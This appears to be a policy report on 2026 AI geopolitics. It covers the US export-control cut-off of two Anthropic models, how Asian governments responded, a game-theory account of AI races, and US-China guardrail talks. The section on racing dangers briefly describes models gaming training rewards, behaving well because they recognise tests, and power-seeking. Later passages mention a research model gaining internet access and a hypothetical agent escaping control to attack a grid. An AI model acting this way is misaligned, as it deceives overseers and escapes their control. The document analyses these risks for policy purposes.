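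This is weak evidence that India was drifting towards China politically. The same group of countries includes South Korea, an American treaty ally, and Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its defence. If both can move towards China in research while relying on America for their security, research ties are a poor guide to political alignment. The method also assigns researchers to the country where they work, so an Indian who takes a job at Stanford counts as American. Emigration of that kind is probably the strongest link between Indian and American AI.

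Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a research centre in its own right, which fits the results better than closer alignment with China. A country whose research grows quickly will find many new partners, so its previously preferred partner will become relatively less important even if their joint papers increase. The trends end in 2021, so they can't show any effect of Pax Silica. They do show India's scientists working with a wider range of partners at a time when its diplomats were drawing closer to Washington.

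### If Washington asks for something

Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to be keen to rent India's spare data-centre capacity as long as US rules left a gap. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department closed much of that gap with a new licence rule. If the United States now asked India to bar Chinese companies from renting compute in Indian data centres, it would mainly need India's help to catch rentals the rule misses, such as those below its limit of about 760 H200 chips and those made through shell companies.

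Refusing would hurt India economically. The United States could put it on the same licence list as Singapore, which was listed a day after signing the San Francisco Declaration. Because American subsidiaries are exempt, Microsoft and Google could carry on while Adani waited for its chips. The listing would hurt the Indian-owned part of the industry, which New Delhi most wants to grow. Washington could also raise tariffs again.

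The United States would lose little from the refusal, since 700 rented chips are too few to train a frontier model. It would lose far more by retaliating hard enough to cause a real break with India. That would endanger the $45 billion that the three American companies plan to invest, and their access to Indian users. It would also deprive Pax Silica of its most populous member and its best hope of manufacturing on a Chinese scale outside China. Washington would therefore probably choose a small, reversible response, such as slowing licences. India could also retaliate in small ways, including by holding up those 30 to 40 approvals, but this would delay data centres that it wants built.

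India would most likely agree, and not just because of the threat. It has required government approval for Chinese investment since 2020, when it also banned TikTok after a deadly border clash, and it has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Bhandari expects any ban on Chinese companies in India's AI supply chains to follow the Huawei pattern rather than come "at the behest of Washington". Such a ban would be weak evidence about India's autonomy, because India would have wanted it anyway.

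Other requests would be a harder test. The answers below are guesses based on how India has behaved so far.

| US request | What India gives up by agreeing | What the US loses if India refuses | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese firms from renting compute | Rent for idle machines; some goodwill in Beijing | Help in finding hidden Chinese customers | Yes, presented as India's own security policy |
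| Stop using Chinese open-weight models | Its best fallback if American models become unavailable | Some sales of American models | No, except perhaps in ministries and the armed forces |
| Stop buying Chinese parts for factories | Components that it can't yet replace | Time in building supply chains outside China | No, with a promise to buy fewer |

India has the best reason to resist US pressure over open-weight models, and the United States would find its demands hardest to enforce there. Indian companies already have copies of the weights, and American inspectors can't easily see which model runs on a chip in Bengaluru. Washington could still make the sale of new chips conditional on dropping Chinese models. If it did, India would face the choice described in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The essay argues that a country like India can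 balance between the great powers as long as they treat AI mainly as something to sell, but has to pick a patron or fall behind if they withhold their best systems for security reasons.

India can't control which of those outcomes it gets, but it could ask for better terms while American companies are still choosing where to build. Bhandari wrote in March that the United States should at least assure its partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. The declaration India had just signed promised only to "endeavor" to provide access. Less than four months later, Washington cut off foreigners' access to two frontier models.

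## The June 2026 cut-off of two frontier models

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to let any foreigner, anywhere, use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick lifted the controls 18 days later, but by then governments across the Indo-Pacific had seen how quickly Washington could cut off access to a model.

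### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict limits on what it would do. Mythos 5, which has fewer limits and is extremely good at finding flaws in software, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that want to find such flaws before attackers do. Anthropic had recently opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

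Lutnick gave no reason for the order but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials had learned of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides still disagree about how serious it was. A White House official called the order a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could do the same things. The company has an interest in that finding, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also told the government that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at this work.

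The order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans also lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Selected organisations in the US and abroad |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Off for all customers | Approved US organisations |
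| 1 July | On general sale again | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, all American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 even though the Indian government could not.

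Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Some Indian reports that month described Mythos 5 as still under export restrictions. The restrictions had legally ended, but foreign partners still lacked access because Anthropic was coordinating with the government before restoring it.

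### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules, but it can also write privately to one company to say that certain transactions now need a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

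Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the second ground to every foreigner, including people in Canberra and Tokyo, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

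Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. The only earlier US control on AI models, in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, covered their weights, and Commerce never enforced it. Customers of Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

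Commerce's best argument is probably that if a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation, access could amount to handing over the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that under Commerce's own rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

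In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is less critical of the government and calls its legal authority plausible. On this view, a single answer could count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to ban all use by foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block such answers.

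Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before a court had ruled, so the weakness of the legal case for the order did not help anyone in Mumbai or Seoul. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, so it complied before arguing, as most companies would.

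### India asks for a promise

India is Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, and a few Indian organisations had received an earlier version of Mythos shortly before the order. On 11 June, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had announced that it would give Claude to 50,000 employees. Within days of the order, the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

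S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, raised the matter in Washington with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. On 25 June Krishnan told reporters the Americans had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. In his account in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*, access will not be an issue "for trusted partners". Helberg spoke only of sensitive discussions and a "gradual, measured approach".

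The assurance is an Indian official's account of a conversation. It doesn't cover models that India has yet to receive, and Washington decides who counts as trusted. The day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick approved his all-American list for Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026), the Indian lawyer Nikhil Narendran wanted the government to ask for the same treatment as US allies, or at least for published criteria. Published criteria would be more useful than a second verbal promise, because India could cite them if Washington broke them.

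Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, plus ₹2 trillion in credit guarantees. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the fund as a quadrupling of annual spending, which greatly understates the increase. One year of Pai's fund would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget and fifty times what the mission received for 2026–27. The mission has struggled to spend much smaller sums, so money may not be the first obstacle. The investor Hemant Mohapatra argued that talent and access to compute matter more.

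Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted Indian organisations to turn to smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, were among those who still favoured building applications, according to Outlook Business. Chandrasekaran's position is unsurprising, since TCS had just committed itself to Claude. The order weakened their argument less than it first seemed to, because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. An Indian application could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best model on general sale until 9 June.

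The IT ministry turned to other AI models as a substitute for Mythos. CERT-In, the national agency for computer emergencies, set up a "war room" to test important software with them, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Krishnan estimated that these models had 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's ability.

The reports cite no test for that figure, which could hide a large gap in capability. In the July British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed about 60 percent as many attack steps as the best US models, but it failed entirely at the harder task of taking over a browser component. A substitute of that quality would find many of the flaws in a bank's software but miss some of the worst.

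### Japan, South Korea and their neighbours

Japan had arranged its access at a high level. On 22 May Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told her of plans to let Japan use Mythos, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some banks had access by 5 June. A week later Lutnick's order ended that access. Bessent had taken part in the US government's calls with Anthropic just before the order.

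Katayama was calm. Four days after the order, she said Japan was still setting up its testing, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". She had received no precise official explanation from Washington and thought one was due. If the United States controlled what others could learn about the affair, she wanted Japan treated as well as any other country. The transcript, in the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), also shows that she worried three days of general release might have given attackers an advantage. She planned to speed up tests with a second company, which she called "Company B". This was evidently OpenAI, whose technology chief was in Japan that day.

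That was a sensible response to trouble at one company, but OpenAI has to obey the same government. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners.

The order also affected South Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Project Glasswing, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026). The science ministry checked the facts and discussed countermeasures the following Monday. Korean experts quoted in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) urged the government to use the country's place in the chip supply chain as leverage and to develop its own foundation model. South Korea could hurt Nvidia by withholding memory chips, but it would lose tax revenue that it plans to use to fund much of its AI programme.

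South Korea's government worked with Anthropic while preparing for another cut-off. By 18 June it had a memorandum of understanding with the company, which was opening an office in Seoul. According to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), a month later the government was pushing for a Korean model to defend critical infrastructure, and fears about access had sped up the work. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that on 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned that controls on the best models could return at any time. He also wanted a review of whether the national model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier.

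Lutnick made no exception for Australia, which shares top-secret intelligence with the United States, or for Singapore, which hosts American warships. Under the order, citizens of both countries needed the same licence as people in Russia.

China had the least to lose from the order. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China and Chinese-owned companies, so they lost little lawful access. The order also sent Chinese developers some new customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who found it absurd that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the British away from American models. The order also came while Commerce was inviting American companies to assemble AI packages for export, and it probably made those packages harder to sell.

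### What existed by December

South Korea has committed the most public money to its response, but its new frontier model project starts in March 2027 at the earliest. The government had begun to doubt its existing programme when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, so the June order mostly reinforced the decision to start a new project.

In India, no bill had been introduced to create Pai's fund when he proposed it, and there is no sign that the government has adopted the idea. CERT-In's testing was under way by July. The closest India had to a working replacement for American models was Sarvam's privately funded service, which opened in November and rented out Chinese models. As for the American assurance, India had belonged to Pax Silica since February, but the San Francisco Declaration, which it signed with nine other members on 15 November, still guaranteed nobody access to controlled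 technology.

### Whether models are harder to contain than chips

Abhivardhan and Panda argue that governments can block chips much more easily than code. The June cut-off showed the reverse for models that run on their developer's servers. One letter to one company stopped the service worldwide in an evening, with no need for customs checks. Nvidia chips already in a data centre in Johor, however, keep running whatever Washington decides, and smugglers have allegedly moved billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The argument does hold for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

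Cutting off a service is also easier than containing the capability it provides. If Anthropic's tests were right, Moonshot already offered the ability that alarmed officials, so Lutnick could keep foreigners from using Fable 5 but could not stop them from finding the same flaws with another model.

The control was also clumsy, because an order against foreigners cut off every American customer. That disruption probably helped to end it quickly. If American companies learn to verify their users' nationality, the next order could leave Americans' access intact, and the US government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

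### Whether allies can count on access

An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, denies that Washington was using a "kill switch" against its friends. It argues that the order applied to foreigners in general because export control was the only legal tool available, and that Americans also lost access to the models. This is convincing about the motive, but less reassuring to a bank in Tokyo that lost access despite a promise from the treasury secretary. The government's first exceptions were for Americans.

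Allies can probably count on access to the models on general sale most of the time, because American companies want the revenue and the Trump administration wants the world to build on American AI. They are less able to count on the models that are best at hacking. Officials are most likely to restrict such a model when its abilities alarm them, which is also when foreign banks and power companies most need it to check their own systems. The restriction may come without a legal order that anyone could challenge, as with the limits on GPT-5.6.

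Control over access to frontier models gave Washington power, which it used in June mainly on Anthropic. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, a large allocation of computing power and quick reports of newly found weaknesses. Washington asked nothing of foreign governments, but they still changed their behaviour. India used part of a summit on minerals and supply chains to ask not to be cut off again.

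Using this power should weaken it, because customers who feel unsafe look for other suppliers. So far it seems to have weakened little. The Daily Pioneer's *Explained: Anthropic’s move to India* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired its third senior manager for India in August. Anthropic's Indian customers can now have their requests processed inside the country, on rented Amazon servers. That may help with data rules, but it would not have helped in June, because Lutnick's order covered foreigners wherever they were.

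### Whether open-weight models are the safer dependence

Some customers left during the shutdown. The American start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. In India, businesses looked more closely at Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Gupta reports that companies that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to test, retrain and certify their systems again.

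The June cut-off was a mild test, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it, and customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before. Those who moved to DeepSeek were probably attracted by the price or worried about another order. An order covering every Claude model, or every American model, would be a much better test of who could manage without them.

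An open-weight model on a country's own machines is the safer choice against an order like that because it would keep working, but the country would still depend on foreign hardware. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) made this point six days after the order about India's own models, which also rely on foreign chips and software.

Open-weight models are not yet good enough to replace the best American models for defence against hackers, and the Indian government acted accordingly. It was still asking for Mythos on 13 July, even though its war room had many alternatives.

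## What race framing does to safety rules and US-China talks

In June 2026 the US government took a few hours to cut foreigners off from two AI models. Rules requiring developers to test their models for everyone's safety have taken years, and opponents often argue that such rules would let China overtake America. That argument depends on what China will do, which depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect America to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how such expectations produce a race.

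### How a story can start a race

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back and develop it carefully. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one state, and the other's scores mirror them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone scores less than shared restraint because the winner ends up with a less safe technology and a frightened rival. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A state does better by holding back only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3.

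If officials see a 0.8 chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If lobbyists then persuade them that the rival is more likely to race than they had thought, and their estimate falls to 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. They race, even though the rival has done nothing new. The rival's officials see this, lower their own estimate and race too. Both states end up with 2 instead of 4, and each now has good evidence that the other is racing.

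A believer in the dominance doctrine would raise the score for racing alone from 3 to 5, because such a person values lasting superiority over every rival more than shared restraint. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is greater than the 4p from holding back for every possible p. The state races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, used in the title of a 2025 paper on the race to AGI.

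People who argue about the race with China often disagree about which of these games the two countries are playing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that Beijing isn't racing towards AGI matters a great deal in the first game, because it raises p, but changes nothing in the second. Talks and visible restraint can be enough in the first game, while the second needs inspections and penalties that make racing alone less attractive.

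The risk of disaster can turn the second game back into the first. Suppose racing ends in catastrophe with probability q, and catastrophe scores 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 5(1 − q), which is less than the 4 from also holding back once q exceeds 20 percent. Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong, 10 to 25 percent, spans that threshold. Even at 25 percent, a state should hold back only if it is at least about 86 percent sure that its rival will too. But these scores make extinction no worse than second place. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse should refuse to race even when the risk is far lower.

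### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States because a rival could overtake it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI.

The danger of losing is the weakest of the three arguments. At most one side can win, and an American government that provoked China into racing might end up behind a country that had not been racing before. That is a good reason not to start a race, but it gives a state little reason to leave one that has already begun, because dropping out guarantees a loss.

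War would also hurt the winner. Faster military AI leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power that fears losing its weapons before it can use them might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as "dead hand". Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A state might also attack because it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon.

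Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither Washington nor Beijing would lightly attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. But a government that merely fears a first strike may still attack early in a crisis, and a crisis over Taiwan is easy to imagine.

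Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology itself. A capable model can learn to earn its training rewards in ways its developers never intended. It may also behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. If a much more intelligent system pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to stop it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

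Racing makes this worse because building a powerful system is quicker than building a safe one. A race takes time and money from safety research, encourages secrecy and gives the least cautious developer an advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who fear defeat enough might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

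The weight this danger deserves depends on how likely powerful AI is to be misaligned, which experts still dispute. But the danger matters even if misalignment is unlikely, because the loss would be permanent and would affect Indians and Indonesians as much as Americans.

### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri examines the belief that a country should give up safety rules in order to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The US vice president, JD Vance, put the case for it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Abiri doesn't deny that states compete over AI. He argues that the sacrifice makes a country less safe even if they do, because it depends on three false assumptions:

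- A lead gained by deregulating will last.
- Safety rules slow developers down a lot.
- Being ahead without rules makes a country safer than being slightly less far ahead with them.

Abiri disputes the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri is right that the American lead has been short, but American companies have kept renewing it.

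His case on the second assumption relies heavily on research into environmental rules, and he credits those rules with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received generous public support, so the example is a weak guide to how far a safety test would set back an AI developer. The delay depends mostly on the rule. Two weeks of testing before a release would use up about a seventh of a three-month lead, while a licence that takes a year would use up all of it.

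Abiri is most convincing on the third. Deregulation removes safeguards against AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons and, later, against AI that nobody can control. All of these harms cross borders. American rules wouldn't bind Moonshot, whose best model anyone can download, and a defender of deregulation can point this out. That is a reason to seek rules in China as well, but it doesn't make an untested American model any safer.

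### The case for speed

Some people think racing could reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the 2025 essay *Racing toward Clarity* that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. States often miscalculate when they can't tell who is stronger, so she suggests that a short period of uncertainty might be safer than a long one. She adds that AGI might also help governments monitor arms control agreements and judge a crisis less emotionally.

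The difficulty is that a rival who sees clearly that it is about to lose may attack instead of accepting the result.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the better argument that the more careful side should be ahead. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending some months on safety while its rivals were still behind. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei has made a similar case for a coalition of democracies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a simpler version of the argument in November 2026, when he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

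Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking and then accepts American terms. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Their main objection is that the plan needs a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

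A single American company can't safely use the national lead to slow down, because if it stops for three months, another American company will pass it. Only a rule that binds all of them would let them slow down together. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports safety regulation in the leading country, whereas companies have used the race to argue against such regulation in Washington and Sacramento.

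### What happened to actual rules

The best-known case is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would help China, as part of a wide campaign against it that included OpenAI and Meta. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

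The veto doesn't prove that the warning about China worked, because Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. Opponents had also said it would hurt start-ups and drive companies out of the state, which a governor of California has more reason to worry about than China. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

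Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the argument about China more directly, warning that America would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Both parties talked constantly about beating China, but the argument did not win over senators who wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians. President Trump revived the effort that December with an order to challenge state AI laws in court.

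Trump also postponed an executive order on AI before signing it on 2 June 2026. Presidents postpone orders for many reasons, so the delay is weak evidence of the race story's influence. Stronger evidence came ten days later, when officials who thought Anthropic's new model was dangerous used export law to restrict foreigners' access to it. A safety flaw is just as dangerous when an American exploits it, but an administration that thinks in terms of a race will find it easier to keep a model from other countries than to regulate it at home.

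Two pauses at OpenAI are evidence against the common claim that no developer can stop without falling behind. In August 2026 the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic and Google could have used those eleven days to get ahead, but OpenAI is still one of the three leading companies.

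The second pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of the best Chinese model's lag in December, so it reduced the US lead only slightly. It was also a response to a specific failure that OpenAI knew how to fix. A company would find it much harder to pause alone for a year with no agreed condition for ending the pause.

### Trump's changing statements

American policy on AI risk depends heavily on Donald Trump, whose position changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. On 24 September, the day he held talks with Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China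 AI Guardrails* (2026).

Two days later the two governments announced regular talks on AI risks. In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same day, he said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

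Trump has been fairly consistent on one point, that he will consider limits if they also bind China and let America keep its lead. A player in the first game would behave this way. But a rival has to estimate p from his statements, which conflict from one week to the next.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing. Officials took up the subject again during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

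Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two written commitments. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, almost everything came from spoken remarks rather than written commitments.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | Written; next session "by November" | Written; next session "in November" |
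| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Written | Written |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Spoken, by Trump | Absent from Xinhua's report |
| AI under human control (November) | Spoken, by Bessent, on military decisions | Written, as Xi's own view |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Spoken, by Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's report |

The September texts match closely, which suggests that diplomats negotiated the wording, but they differ on the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

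An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped an American company's control and attacked a Chinese power grid. Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and help to stop it. The channel, which some headlines compared to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, would work only if both governments answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit also included a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, so both governments apparently know about this weakness.

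In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua mentions neither a deal on guardrails nor a session of the new dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but nobody has published a list of them.

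The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and described this as one of the trip's major achievements. He gave two versions of the agreement. One was that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which could cover every drone strike. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would restrict hardly anybody, since no government plans to let a computer start a war by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

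Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that in writing, so either can cite it to the other. Beijing can still say that it never agreed to Bessent's broader version, or that it agreed to something different.

The United States and China kept competing throughout the talks. The new chip limits came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted afterwards that the rivalry wouldn't affect the military agreement. He may be right, because the United States and the Soviet Union also signed arms control treaties while competing in other areas. But those treaties had numerical limits and inspectors, which the AI talks lack.

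Rendall and colleagues expect limits on AI itself to be hard to verify, so they suggest that the United States and China take the easier step of sharing safety methods first. Each has a reason to share, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want existing international forums on AI safety to include Chinese experts. The new dialogue would be a sensible place to pursue both proposals, if the shared methods don't also help the recipient build more powerful models, which can be hard to tell in advance.

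### Countries outside the room

India and Japan would benefit, without giving anything up, from any US-Chinese agreement that made war or a loss of control over AI less likely. They worry about what else an agreement might contain. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. One way to do that would be to ban companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. Such a ban might well make the world safer, but it would also remove the fallback that Indian companies adopted after the American cut-off in June.

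India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, calling it discriminatory. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the treaty, which recognised as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then spent decades under restrictions on nuclear technology. It would raise the same objection to a pact under which two countries could build frontier AI and the rest were expected to abstain, however good the safety case for it.

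Japan has more reason to worry about the United States and China trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed AI and Taiwan in the same meeting, and Xinhua reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Nothing suggests that he traded one for the other. But Taiwan is only about a hundred kilometres from the nearest Japanese island, and the Japanese government would learn of such a trade only after it was made.

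Governments outside the talks have made their own proposals. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Modi called for a global compact against the misuse of AI, with human oversight, safety built into the design of systems, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. The New Delhi Declaration, three months later, contained no such bans and was mostly about access. In 2023, as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct. Under the code, developers test their models for risks and report publicly on what they do. China doesn't belong to the G7, so the code leaves out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

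The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

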